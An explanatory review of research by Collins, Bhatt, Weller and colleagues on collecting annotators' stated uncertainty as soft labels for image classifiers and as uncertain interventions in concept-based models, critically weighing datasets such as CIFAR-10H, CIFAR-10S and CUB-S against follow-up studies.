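# Umang Bhatt, Katherine Collins and colleagues on eliciting human uncertainty and soft labels

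## Hard labels, soft labels and the case for asking each person how sure they are

Image classifiers usually learn from pictures labelled by people, called annotators, who can usually give only one answer per picture. Between 2022 and 2024, Katherine Collins, Umang Bhatt, Adrian Weller and colleagues studied what happens when people may also state how sure they are. They began with labels for image classifiers, then studied people who correct a model's intermediate predictions (in concept-based models), and later the human feedback used to train reward models, which score the outputs of other models. They were initially concerned that a single answer discards part of what the annotator knows. They also had a practical reason to ask each annotator for more, since annotators can be scarce. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) point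 out that it may be hard to recruit many annotators in fields like medicine or criminal justice, and that a person with impaired vision who teaches a device to recognise objects may be its only annotator.

Collins studied brain and cognitive sciences at MIT before starting a machine learning PhD at Cambridge under Weller. Weller also supervised Bhatt's PhD. Bhatt is now an assistant professor at Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) and a fellow of King's College. Weller is a director of research in machine learning at Cambridge and, according to CHIA's profile *Adrian Weller*, heads work on safe and ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

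### One blurry picture

A colour photograph shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels can be so blurry that it might show a car or a truck. If the classifier has ten classes, a hard label puts all the probability on one of them, such as 1 on car and 0 on the rest. A soft label spreads the probability over several classes, such as 0.7 on car and 0.3 on truck. Both labels are lists of ten numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so the same training procedure can use either.

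Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, give a statistical argument for soft labels. A classifier should perform well on new pictures, averaged over the probability of each class given the picture. Training on the single most popular class is the best way to achieve this only if every other class has zero probability. That is nearly true for a clear photograph of a frog but false for the car-or-truck picture. Hard labels also ignore how a model spreads probability among the wrong classes. If the label is car, a model that puts 0.7 on car gets the same penalty whether the other 0.3 goes to truck or to frog.

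Nobody can read the true probabilities off the picture, of course. The cheapest substitute is a formula. Uniform label smoothing takes a fraction β of the probability away from the hard label and shares it equally among all K classes:

$$y^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\beta)\,y^{\text{hard}} + \beta \cdot \tfrac{1}{K}$$

Collins and colleagues tried the method with β = 0.05, which, with ten classes, gives the labelled class a probability of 0.955 and each of the others 0.005. This discourages overconfidence, but it assigns a picture of a deer the same probability of being a ship as of being a dog.

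Another option is to take the probabilities from a model. In knowledge distillation, the outputs of a trained "teacher" network become the labels for a "student". *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models*, for example, describes combining the outputs of 1,000 networks to label cancer pathology reports for a single network. These labels carry information about which classes resemble each other. But Peterson and colleagues object that the teacher is not guaranteed to have learned the right resemblances, so they used people's judgments instead.

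### CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, from airplanes to trucks. Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label its 10,000 test images. Each person chose one of the ten classes for each of 200 images. After dropping 14 people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 511,400 clicks, about 51 per image and at least 47 for each. They used the share of clicks that each class received as the image's soft label and named the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H. They paid $1.50 per participant, a little under $3,900 in total.

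The average participant matched the official labels 95% of the time, according to *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019), which describes the same collection. The lowest agreement for any image was 9%. Most of the uncertainty was in roughly 30% of the images.

Peterson and colleagues then trained eight network designs, once on hard labels and once on the click shares. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy rose from 83.5% with hard labels to 84.5% with click shares. On a test set chosen to be less like the training images, in which zebras count as horses, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The gains were small but appeared for every design on every test set.

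To test whether human labels helped because they came from people or only because they were soft, the researchers took networks already trained on hard labels and trained them further in several ways. They scored the results by cross-entropy, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the label's, so lower is better. For VGG, one of the eight designs, cross-entropy against human labels on held-out images was 0.54 after more training on hard labels, 0.47 with mixup (a technique that blends pairs of images and their labels), 0.42 with one average human label per class, and 0.34 with a separate human label per image.

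That comparison somewhat favours the last method, because the test labels came from the same crowd as the training labels. On 2,000 newer images with ordinary hard labels, VGG scored nearly the same with per-image labels (0.48) as with per-class ones (0.49), and another design, PyramidNet, did slightly better with per-class labels. So there is good evidence that human confusions help a classifier, but weaker evidence that researchers need to measure them for each image.

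The approach spread anyway. In *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020) found that soft labels from crowd annotations worked in several other AI tasks. More recently, *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* describes a system that learned from all the pathologists' differing annotations instead of a majority vote.

### Counting votes or averaging probabilities

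All of these labels come from counting. If M annotators each choose one class for image x, the soft label is

$$P_{\text{votes}}(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[y^m = k]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if annotator m chose class k and 0 otherwise. Collins and colleagues propose asking each annotator for a probability $p_k^m$ on each class, and averaging those:

$$P_{\text{stated}}(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^m$$

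If every annotator is certain, each $p_k^m$ is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest. These are the terms in the first sum, so the two formulas give the same label. Voting is therefore the second formula with every annotator treated as certain. If there is also only one annotator, the result is an ordinary hard label.

Bhatt, Collins and colleagues give an example of how that treatment can lose information. Suppose every annotator is 51% sure that a picture shows a car and 49% sure that it shows a truck. They all click "car" when asked for one answer, so the label is 1 for car and 0 for truck, the same as for a picture that nobody doubts. Hiring more annotators does not help, because they will also click "car". Averaging the annotators' stated probabilities instead gives 0.51 for car and 0.49 for truck.

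So votes measure disagreement between people and can entirely miss doubt within one person. *A Soft Label Method for Medical Image Segmentation with Multirater Annotations* similarly argues that averaging several raters' outlines of a lesion reflects the variation among raters but keeps each rater's overconfidence.

The example is extreme, though, because it assumes that everyone has the same leaning and always clicks the likelier class. People see a blurry picture somewhat differently, and some who are torn will click "truck", so the vote shares reflect part of the individual doubt. If people clicked each class in proportion to their belief in it, the shares in a large enough vote would match the average of the probabilities they state. How much information voting loses in practice is an empirical question.

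Averaging stated probabilities also loses information. If 51% of people are certain that an image shows a car and 49% are certain that it shows a truck, the average is 0.51 for car and 0.49 for truck, the same as for the crowd in which everyone is torn. The two cases may call for different remedies. A sharper photograph could settle the doubt of people who are torn, while people who are certain but disagree may be using different definitions of a truck. Telling the cases apart requires keeping the individual answers.

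Another objection is that people are bad at judging probabilities. Collins and colleagues grant that psychologists have documented biases in these judgements, and that one person's "50%" may not mean the same as another's. Drawing on the statistician Anthony O'Hagan's work on expert judgement, they reply that careful elicitation (the wording and procedure used to ask) can get reliable answers, and that forcing an unsure person to give one hard label only makes the problem worse. The claim about hard labels seems too hasty, because a badly calibrated number could mislead a model more than a hard label would. Only training models on both kinds of label can show which does better.

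### How to score the models

Cross-entropy for one image is

$$-\sum_{k} P(k \mid x)\,\log f_k(x)$$

where P is the test label and $f_k(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class k. Take the 51/49 label and two models. One puts 0.99 on car and 0.01 on truck, and scores 2.26. The other answers 0.51 and 0.49, and scores 0.69. Now swap in the hard label that the unanimous vote would have produced. The overconfident model scores 0.01 and the hesitant one 0.67, so the ranking flips. Which model looks better depends on whose labels the tester uses, and this matters a good deal when the training labels and the test labels come from the same people.

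Scores on different test sets are therefore also not comparable, because softer test labels raise every model's score. The lowest possible score on a label is the label's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. This minimum is zero for a hard label and 0.69 for the 51/49 label.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. To measure a model's calibration error, Collins and colleagues group its predictions by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and combine the gaps into one number (a root mean square). If a model is 90% sure about each of a hundred images and gets 70 of them right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. A prediction counts as correct when the model's top class matches the top class of the human label. On the 51/49 picture, "truck" counts as wrong, so this measure leaves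 out most of the uncertainty in the label.

For robustness they use the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM). It works out, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would raise the model's loss, and then shifts all of them by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big)$$

The altered image looks much the same to a person. The score is the model's loss on that image, and again lower is better. In tests by Peterson and colleagues, human labels roughly halved this loss compared with hard labels, and they raised accuracy under attack in five of the eight model designs.

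But FGSM takes only one step, while an attacker can take many. When Peterson and colleagues ran a multi-step attack, accuracy fell to 0% for networks trained on hard labels and to 1% for those trained on human labels. So a low FGSM loss is better evidence that a model is less confident in its mistakes than that it can withstand an attacker.

### Earlier attempts to record confidence

Researchers had asked annotators about their confidence well before 2022. Collins and colleagues cite Branson, Wah and colleagues (2010), who in *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* built a system that identifies birds by asking the user a series of questions and allows for imperfect answers. In medicine, Nguyen, Valizadegan and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Learning classification models with soft-label information*, recorded an expert's choice between two classes and how strongly the expert felt about it,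 and trained models on both. Xue and Hauskrecht, in *Active Learning of Classification Models with Likert-Scale Feedback*, collected confidence on a graded scale and added a rule for picking the examples expected to change the model most.

*Cost-effective labeling of data*, a medical paper from the University of Pittsburgh, argues that stating how sure you are typically takes little effort compared with choosing the label itself. This is plausible for a doctor who has just worked through a patient's data, but much less obvious for someone labelling a picture they recognise at a glance.

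According to Collins and colleagues, earlier work of this kind recorded confidence only in the most probable label, or only where there were two classes. With two classes, one probability determines the other, since someone who is 70% sure a disease is present is 30% sure it is absent. With ten classes, someone who is 70% sure a picture shows a car might think a truck is more likely than a frog, but uniform smoothing divides the other 30% evenly. Collins and colleagues believe they were the first to train a classifier on soft labels for which each annotator had given probabilities over several classes. That claim needs some qualification, because for their dataset, CIFAR-10S, they asked each person for at most two probabilities and a list of classes that the picture could not show, then used a rule to fill in the rest.

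## Crowdsourced soft labels and the image classifiers trained on them

CIFAR-10S covers 1,000 of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10H. Collins and colleagues chose 886 of them because their CIFAR-10H votes were widely spread (an entropy of at least 0.25). The other 114 had drawn almost no disagreement. The team recruited 248 people in the United States, all native English speakers, through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each person saw 27 images, two of them repeats, so about six people judged each image.

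Annotators picked the most probable class and typed in its probability from 0 to 100. They could add a second class with its own probability, and they ticked every class that the picture was "definitely not". Collins and colleagues asked for at most two probabilities because about 77% of the CIFAR-10H pictures had votes on only two classes.

The instructions also asked annotators to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond, because earlier research had found that people give more representative answers when they take this outside view. But this makes it unclear whose uncertainty the numbers measure. An annotator who types 70% for truck may be 70% sure, or may expect 70 out of 100 people to click "truck". In the earlier example, where everyone is 51% sure the image shows a car, an annotator who expects all 100 workers to click "car" should answer 100%, so the label omits the doubt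 that stated probabilities were meant to record.

The wording also makes the new labels' resemblance to CIFAR-10H less surprising, since the annotators were partly predicting a vote. The entropies of the two sets of labels have a correlation of 0.596. Annotators' answers were fairly stable when a picture was repeated. Only about 7% of people changed their top class, and the rest changed its probability by an average of 6%.

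In CIFAR-10S, the annotators' top class matched the official label about 84% of the time, compared with 95% in CIFAR-10H. Collins and colleagues attribute the difference to their decision not to exclude anyone for low accuracy alone. The choice of pictures must matter too, because the 95% is an average over all 10,000 pictures and CIFAR-10S consists mostly of the hardest ones.

### From a few answers to ten probabilities

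Suppose an annotator gives 70% to truck and 20% to automobile. That leaves 10% and eight classes. One option is to spread the 10% evenly. The other, which Collins and colleagues call "clamp", gives it only to classes that the annotator did not rule out. If the annotator ruled out six, the labels are:

| Class | Even spread | Clamp |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 70% | 70% |
| Automobile | 20% | 20% |
| Each of the two classes not ruled out | 1.25% | 5% |
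| Each of the six classes ruled out | 1.25% | 0% |

CIFAR-10S uses the clamped version, with an extra rule for people who give the full 100% to their top one or two classes but don't rule out all the others. Collins and colleagues assume that these people still consider the remaining classes possible, and reserve about a tenth of the probability for them. They chose that fraction because it worked best on held-out data. Someone who is certain that an image shows a frog, but doesn't mark the other nine classes as impossible, therefore gets a soft label, so some of the softness in CIFAR-10S comes from this rule rather than from the annotators.

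### Six people against fifty-one

The training set had 7,000 photographs. Collins and colleagues varied the labels on 900 of them and kept the official hard labels on the other 6,100. They trained three network designs (ResNet-34A, ResNet-50 and VGG-11) five times each and averaged the results. The scores below are for 3,000 other photographs with CIFAR-10H labels. Lower scores are better, and the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

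| Labels on the 900 pictures | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Official hard labels | 2.026 ± 0.18 | 0.277 ± 0.01 |
| Random labels | 1.770 ± 0.16 | 0.226 ± 0.02 |
| Uniform labels (10% on every class) | 1.599 ± 0.13 | 0.203 ± 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10S, averaged | 1.369 ± 0.07 | 0.203 ± 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10H, averaged | 1.325 ± 0.07 | 0.201 ± 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10S, de-aggregated | 1.281 ± 0.06 | 0.184 ± 0.01 |
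| CIFAR-10H, de-aggregated | 1.293 ± 0.08 | 0.194 ± 0.01 |

Averaged labels from six people did about as well as averaged votes from 51, and the intervals overlap. Both clearly beat hard labels.

The uniform labels contain no information about the pictures, yet they achieved about two thirds of CIFAR-10S's improvement in cross-entropy over hard labels and matched its calibration error exactly. Most of the benefit of the averaged labels therefore seems to come from no longer training the model to be certain about ambiguous pictures. The rest of the improvement in cross-entropy, from 1.599 to 1.369, comes from what people know about each picture. That part looks real, since the intervals do not overlap.

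In de-aggregated training, the model sees one annotator's label at a time, drawn at random for each batch. The average gradient at any point in training is the same as with the averaged label, because cross-entropy is linear in the label's probabilities. Only the variation from batch to batch differs. Models trained on CIFAR-10S and on CIFAR-10H both did better this way than with averaged labels. The two differ by 0.012 in cross-entropy in this setting, and their intervals overlap on every measure. Collins and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they report "substantial benefits" of CIFAR-10S over CIFAR-10H.

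CIFAR-10S has a much clearer advantage with very few annotators. When each image had one annotator, cross-entropy was 1.58 ± 0.08 for soft labels from CIFAR-10S and 2.17 ± 0.11 for single clicks from CIFAR-10H. With two annotators, it was 1.49 ± 0.08 and 1.71 ± 0.15, and these last two intervals barely overlap.

A lone doctor or a visually impaired user would be in this situation, so it matters most to Collins and colleagues' argument. But 1.58 is almost the same as the 1.599 for uniform labels. The experiment needed one more comparison, in which a formula softens the single click. Without it, the results don't show whether the model learned anything from the lone annotator's doubts or whether those doubts just kept it from becoming overconfident.

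### Fewer people but more time

Collins and colleagues needed about 8.5 times fewer people per picture than CIFAR-10H did. But each soft label took a median of 32 seconds, against about 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10H click on the same pictures. At those speeds, six soft labels for a picture take 192 seconds, while 51 clicks take about 92. The 92 seconds exclude CIFAR-10H's practice phase, but that phase would have to be long to make up the difference.

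Bhatt, Collins and colleagues call the extra time a significant limitation and say it is not clear that their labels have an advantage once total annotation time is counted.

The two methods were closer in cost. The CIFAR-10H team paid about 39 cents per picture. Collins and colleagues paid $8 an hour, so 192 seconds cost about 43 cents.

Whether time or people matter more depends on the project. If only one person can label the data and that person has time to spare, spending 32 seconds on a soft label may be worthwhile. Doctors are scarce, but their time is also expensive, and a doctor could give about 18 single labels in those 32 seconds. Labeling 18 new pictures might help a model more than one careful label would. The study kept the number of pictures fixed, so it didn't test this.

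### What the probabilities add

To simulate annotators who name classes without giving probabilities, Collins and colleagues assigned equal probability to each person's top two classes. Cross-entropy was 1.300 ± 0.06 with these labels and 1.281 ± 0.06 with the full labels. The full labels also did better on 100 pictures with CIFAR-10S test labels (2.355 against 2.448), but the intervals overlap in both comparisons. They conclude that probabilities help, which may be true, but the gain is very small.

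Bhatt, Collins and colleagues estimate that having six people each pick two classes would take a total of 77 seconds per picture, assuming that each of the five parts of an answer takes equally long. That would be quicker than collecting 51 clicks, for almost the same score, but nobody timed people picking only two classes.

A theoretical result helps explain why the numbers add so little. Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, split the error of a soft label into two parts. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the label's cross-entropy against the true probabilities minus the lowest possible score. Let q be the true probability of the class that the annotator chose, and q̂ the probability that the soft label gives it. Let r and r̂ be the true and the assigned proportions among all the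 other classes. Then

$$\text{error} = \underbrace{q\log\frac{q}{\hat q} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\hat q}}_{\text{wrong confidence}} + \underbrace{(1-q)\,D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,\hat r)}_{\text{wrong alternatives}}$$

Suppose the true probabilities are 70% truck, 20% automobile and 5% for each of two other classes. A label that gives truck the correct 70% but spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes has an error of 0.40. The error is only 0.15 for a label that gives truck 90% but divides the other 10% in the right proportions.

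Sugiyama and Uchida slightly overstate their conclusion that the essential information is about the alternatives and not about confidence in the chosen class. If the true probability of truck were only 40%, giving it 90% would by itself add an error of 0.75. Confidence matters a good deal on very ambiguous pictures, of which CIFAR-10S has many.

In experiments on eight datasets, the researchers moved 10% of the probability from the hard label to the one or two most likely alternatives. This beat both hard labels and label smoothing at every training set size. But the alternatives came from a neural network whose outputs the researchers treated as the truth, so the experiments do not show that annotators can name them equally well.

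Label smoothing takes no extra annotator time, and it did well in the comparison by Collins and colleagues. On the CIFAR-10H test labels, smoothing had a lower calibration error than de-aggregated CIFAR-10S (0.175 against 0.184) and a lower loss under the FGSM attack (7.0 against 8.4), but a higher cross-entropy (1.368 against 1.281). On the CIFAR-10S test labels, the human labels did better on all three measures, though only slightly on calibration. The intervals overlap in all six comparisons. Smoothing also benefited from official labels, which a new project would not have.

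### Judging blended pictures

Mixup blends two training pictures and mixes their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is three quarters horse and one quarter ship is labelled 0.75 horse and 0.25 ship. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) tested whether people see such pictures in those proportions.

They showed 2,070 blends to 81 people, told them which two classes each blend contained, and asked them to set the proportion of each class and their confidence on sliders. They again phrased the questions in terms of what other participants would say. The median answer took 8.4 seconds, about a quarter of the time for a CIFAR-10S label.

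People's estimates followed an S-shaped curve rather than the straight line that mixup assumes. Estimates for individual pictures could be far from that curve. For one blend that was half bird and half cat, the average answer was 99% bird. Average confidence fell from 0.79 for the most lopsided blends to 0.63 for even ones.

Collins and colleagues then added the blends to 7,000 ordinary photographs and trained two network designs:

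| Labels on the blends | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| No blends added | 2.02 ± 0.12 |
| Standard mixup proportions | 1.65 ± 0.11 |
| People's proportions | 1.78 ± 0.12 |
| People's proportions, softened by their confidence | 1.48 ± 0.06 |

Replacing the standard proportions with people's own made the model slightly worse, although the intervals overlap. Adding confidence more than made up for that.

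The researchers converted each confidence rating ω (from 0 to 1) into an amount of smoothing, 50 × 0.0001^ω. This gives 0.03 at a confidence of 0.79 and 0.15 at 0.63, so blends that people found hard got much softer labels. They did not try the same moderate smoothing for every blend, so some of the improvement may come from softer labels in general and not from knowing which blends people found hard. Softness alone isn't enough, however, since completely uniform labels on the blends gave a cross-entropy of 2.16, no better than leaving the blends out.

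Mixup normally makes new blends for each batch, so people can't be asked about every one. Collins and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to people's answers for each pair of classes and used the curves to label new blends. With these labels, cross-entropy was 1.16, compared with 1.15 for standard mixup, and calibration error was the same. But the curves used only the proportions people gave and left out their confidence, which was what had helped.

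In a small follow-up, eight people labelled 100 blends without being told which classes were in them. They put 38% of the probability on classes that were not in the blend. Any label limited to the two original classes misses that probability, however well someone chooses the proportions.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) at the University of Sheffield used annotators' confidence to make soft labels for text. They used 3,221 tweets labelled by attitude to COVID-19 vaccines and 1,480 articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation, sorted into ten topics. On the tweets, classifiers trained on soft labels without confidence had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 71.0 averaged over the classes. The score rose to 73.7 when the labels took confidence into account, and to 74.5 when they also included a second choice.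 On the articles, adding confidence raised F1 from 68.2 to 71.1.

Much of that gain does not depend on soft labels. When Wu and colleagues used confidence only to weight the votes and then trained on the winning hard label, F1 on the tweets was already 73.1. Soft labels mainly improved calibration on the tweets, reducing the error from 0.198 to 0.107. The second choices also came from a later round of annotation, so they may not match what the original annotators would have picked.

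In *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, a follow-up from the same university, Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024) had six students label about 2,100 pairs of a false claim and a social media post, then trained two language models on the labels. Confidence-based soft labels alone gave slightly lower F1 scores than hard labels for both models (0.691 against 0.699, and 0.730 against 0.738), but they reduced calibration error from 0.151 to 0.071 for one model and from 0.116 to 0.093 for the other.

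Soft labels did best when Cook and colleagues also gave more weight to annotators who agreed with others and with their own earlier answers. This raised F1 to 0.740 and 0.756, but only the 0.740 result was a statistically significant improvement over hard labels.

de Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, saw a similar pattern on a real dataset with confidence scores. Soft-label methods matched hard-label methods at predicting the class and gave more accurate confidence estimates. Across these studies, better calibration is a more dependable benefit of asking for confidence than better accuracy.

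In the most recent work to use CIFAR-10S, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) raise a further doubt about comparisons with hard labels. Asking several people about a picture can also correct a wrong label, so a model may improve because its labels are more accurate rather than because they are soft. This objection applies to the CIFAR-10S experiments too, since their hard labels were the official ones and not the annotators' top choices.

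Pavlovic and colleagues separated the effect of soft labels from the effect of correcting the original labels. They collected new labels for handwritten digits and trained models on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. For digits from the standard MNIST collection on which people disagreed, the new majority labels lowered the accuracy of one network, LeNet, by 0.2 points, and soft labels then raised it by 2.9. For artificially ambiguous digits on which people agreed, the new majority labels added 14.8 points and soft labels added another 4.0. So soft labels help even after the labels are corrected, but correcting poor original labels can help much more.

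They also trained four network designs on CIFAR-10S, using either the full soft labels or only each label's top class. With soft labels, the networks' confidence varied less between training runs and was lower on pictures with high label entropy. The researchers say these initial results need further validation.

For their own digit images, Pavlovic and colleagues kept about six annotators per image but replaced numerical probabilities with a "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. They made this change because people are poor at putting numbers on their confidence.

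## What happens when unsure people correct a concept-based model

The CIFAR-10S annotators gave their labels before training. People can also step in later, when a model is already making predictions, and they may be just as unsure then. Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied this with concept-based models, which first predict features that people can name, called concepts, and then predict the answer from them:

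$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Here x might be a chest X-ray. The first part, g, gives each concept a probability, such as 0.1 for a lung lesion and 0.2 for a fracture. The second part, f, turns these numbers into a diagnosis. If a radiologist sees a lesion, they can replace the 0.1 with 1, and f recalculates the diagnosis without retraining. This is called an intervention. Some reward models have the same two-step design.

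Earlier research usually assumed that the person correcting the model is an "oracle", always certain and always right. Collins and colleagues object that a doctor may be unsure whether a lesion is present, and that people can't describe a bird's tail when they can't see it. Since concept values are already probabilities, the doctor could enter 0.7 instead of 1.

An intervention replaces the model's estimate, which can do harm even when the person's estimate is reasonable. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 to a lesion that is there, and a radiologist who is 70% sure of it enters 0.7. The probability falls from 0.95 to 0.7 even though both estimates favour a lesion. If the estimates were independent and half of all cases had lesions, combining them would give about 0.98.

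Collins and colleagues tested two designs. In a concept bottleneck model, f receives one number per concept. In a concept embedding model, it receives a list of numbers per concept, which can carry extra information about the picture. They focused on embedding models because bottleneck models did much worse with uncertain interventions.

### Simulated doubt

For their first test they built UMNIST, in which each example consists of ten handwritten digits, all zeros or ones. The model has to add them up, and the ten concepts are whether each digit is a one. A setting δ, between 0 and 1, controls how uncertain the concept values are:

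$$c_i \sim \begin{cases} \text{Uniform}(0,\ \delta) & \text{if digit } i \text{ is } 0 \\ \text{Uniform}(1-\delta,\ 1) & \text{if digit } i \text{ is } 1 \end{cases}$$

The researchers also blended each digit with its opposite in the same proportion, so a value of 0.3 goes with a picture that is 30% a one and 70% a zero.

Models trained on concept labels without uncertainty lost much of the benefit of interventions when they were uncertain. The drop was especially sharp for embedding models at δ = 0.6.

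The formula suggests two causes. Up to δ = 0.5, zeros always get values below 0.5 and ones get values above it, so rounding would recover every digit. Any loss from the interventions at these levels probably arises because f rarely received intermediate values in training. At δ = 0.6, the two ranges overlap between 0.4 and 0.6. A third of the values fall in this overlap, where they carry no information about the digit, and rounding all ten values would get every digit right only about 16% of the time. At δ = 1, the values are pure noise, so no model could benefit from them.

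When the test uncertainty level was 0.4 or 0.6, models trained on somewhat uncertain concepts, at a level of 0.2 or 0.4, were more accurate than models trained on certain concepts. Too much uncertainty in training hurt accuracy, which makes sense because at high δ the concept values carry little information about the digits and f learns to give them little weight.

The second simulation used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with 14 labels. The model predicted one label, "No Finding", from the other 13. As in the first simulation, interventions helped less as the simulated doubt grew, and training with some doubt recovered part of the benefit.

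CheXpert also has real "uncertain" marks on about 5% of its annotations. When Collins and colleagues entered these as 0, the same value as for an absent concept, interventions helped less than when they entered any other value. Recording doubt was useful here because the alternative was to mark the concept absent. Some of the marks, however, may come from the process that extracted the labels rather than from a doctor's doubt.

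Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped some of the concept labels in training data and then made deliberately wrong interventions. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few mistakes, but models trained on flipped labels lost much more. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, even correcting every concept perfectly brought accuracy to only 53.1%, compared with 99.8% with clean labels. This probably doesn't contradict the earlier finding that uncertain training labels help, because a flipped label assigns full confidence to the wrong answer, while a moderately soft label still gives the right answer more weight.

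### What "probably" means

CUB is a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Its annotators described each bird in 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To use these marks in an intervention, researchers must turn them into probabilities. Collins and colleagues tried several values for "probably" and found that the choice sometimes changed the model's accuracy greatly.

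They also had to decide which options the annotator was unsure about. Suppose someone marks a beak as "probably" dagger-shaped, and the researchers read "probably" as 0.7. The annotator may be hesitating only between dagger and pointed, which Collins and colleagues call narrow doubt. Or the doubt may be broad and cover every shape:

| Beak shape | Narrow doubt | Broad doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Dagger | 0.7 | 0.7 |
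| Pointed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rounded | 0 | 0.3 |
| Each other shape | 0 | 0.3 |

The broad values add up to more than 1 because the model treats each shape as a separate yes-or-no concept. With nine shapes, the eight alternatives add up to 2.4, against 0.7 for dagger. Each alternative adds some support for species that the annotator may have ruled out, and the same can happen in other concept groups. The broad values substantially reduced the benefit of interventions. Collins and colleagues think this is because they make annotators look less confident than they were. But the narrow version is also a guess, because we can't tell from a single "probably" which alternatives the annotator had in mind.

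In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) used annotators' certainty ratings without converting them to numbers. They gave text-only language models a list of the features that CUB annotators had seen in a bird and asked which of seven to nine species it was. Adding the annotators' "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" to each feature improved all three models' F1 scores in every setting, by 2.0 to 7.8 points, so the ratings contain useful information even as words. The task was much easier than choosing among 200 species, though, and models that could also see the picture gained at most 2.1 points.

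Collins and colleagues also averaged the soft labels of all annotators over all pictures of a species. Interventions with these averages gave much higher accuracy than interventions with individual labels. One reason is that many concepts in CUB have few annotations, often of low quality, and averaging cancels out some of the errors.

The other reason is that looking up a species' average requires knowing the species, which the model is supposed to predict, and this makes the comparison less impressive. Every bird of a species also gets the same values, whatever the photograph shows. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that a bird photographed from behind may still have the label "striped breast". A person correcting the model could not supply such values from the picture alone. Using the averages in training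 is fair because the species is known then, and doing so also made models more accurate when the interventions came from individual marks.

### CUB-S

Collins and colleagues built an interface called UElic, where annotators give probabilities directly so that researchers don't have to guess what they meant. For each concept group, people select the options they find plausible and drag a bar to show how likely each one is. The researchers recruited 89 people through Prolific, and each annotated two bird pictures, covering all 28 concept groups. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, has 4,984 soft annotations. About half of the pictures had been misclassified by both model designs in all four training runs, so CUB-S is harder than a random sample of CUB.

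Most annotators were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. The overall results make calibration look somewhat better than it was, because people correctly gave zero to many rare options, such as purple. People tended to make small probabilities too small and large ones too large. Collins and colleagues suggest that people save effort by selecting only a few options, which leaves the rest at zero, and by rounding up to 100 when one option seems very likely.

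The most common values for the selected options were 0 and 100, but there was also a peak at 50, where the bars start. So some of the apparent uncertainty may come from people who didn't move a bar.

Another problem with the calibration results is that the "correct" answers were the original CUB annotations averaged over each species, which Collins and colleagues stress are not definitive. They are least suitable when part of the bird is hidden. Someone who can't see a bird's back and spreads the probability over several patterns is being honest, but this may count as an error because the species usually has one pattern.

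Collins and colleagues then used the CUB-S answers as interventions, adding them either in random order or in the order chosen by a method called Skyline. Skyline uses the correct species to pick whichever answer most raises that species' probability. It can't be used in practice, but it approximates the best possible order. Even with Skyline, accuracy rose quickly at first and then fell as the less helpful answers were added. Some interventions turned a right prediction into a wrong one. Training on uncertain concepts reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

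The experiments replaced idealised corrections with real people's answers, so *How sure is sure?*, the University of Cambridge's news article about the study, is misleading when it reports that "performance degraded rapidly when machines were replaced with humans". The choice of concepts also contributed to the error. Following common practice, the researchers kept only 112 of CUB's more than 300 concepts, and annotators had put a substantial share of their probability on the ones left out. If someone puts 80% on a colour that isn't among the 112, the model receives only the other 20%.

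### Should models ask people who are badly calibrated?

These results strengthen the objection that people are bad at judging probabilities. Collins and colleagues again reply that forcing people to answer with certainty may be worse, especially when the picture doesn't show the answer. They add that some people are well calibrated, and that some errors are predictable, so a model could learn to correct them.

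The last point is reasonable for errors that most people share, such as rounding up to 100. Correcting one person's habits is harder because it requires a record of that person's earlier answers. Collins and colleagues leave this to future work. They also don't report how the models would have performed if the same 89 people had had to choose one option per group, which would have tested their claim about forced certainty.

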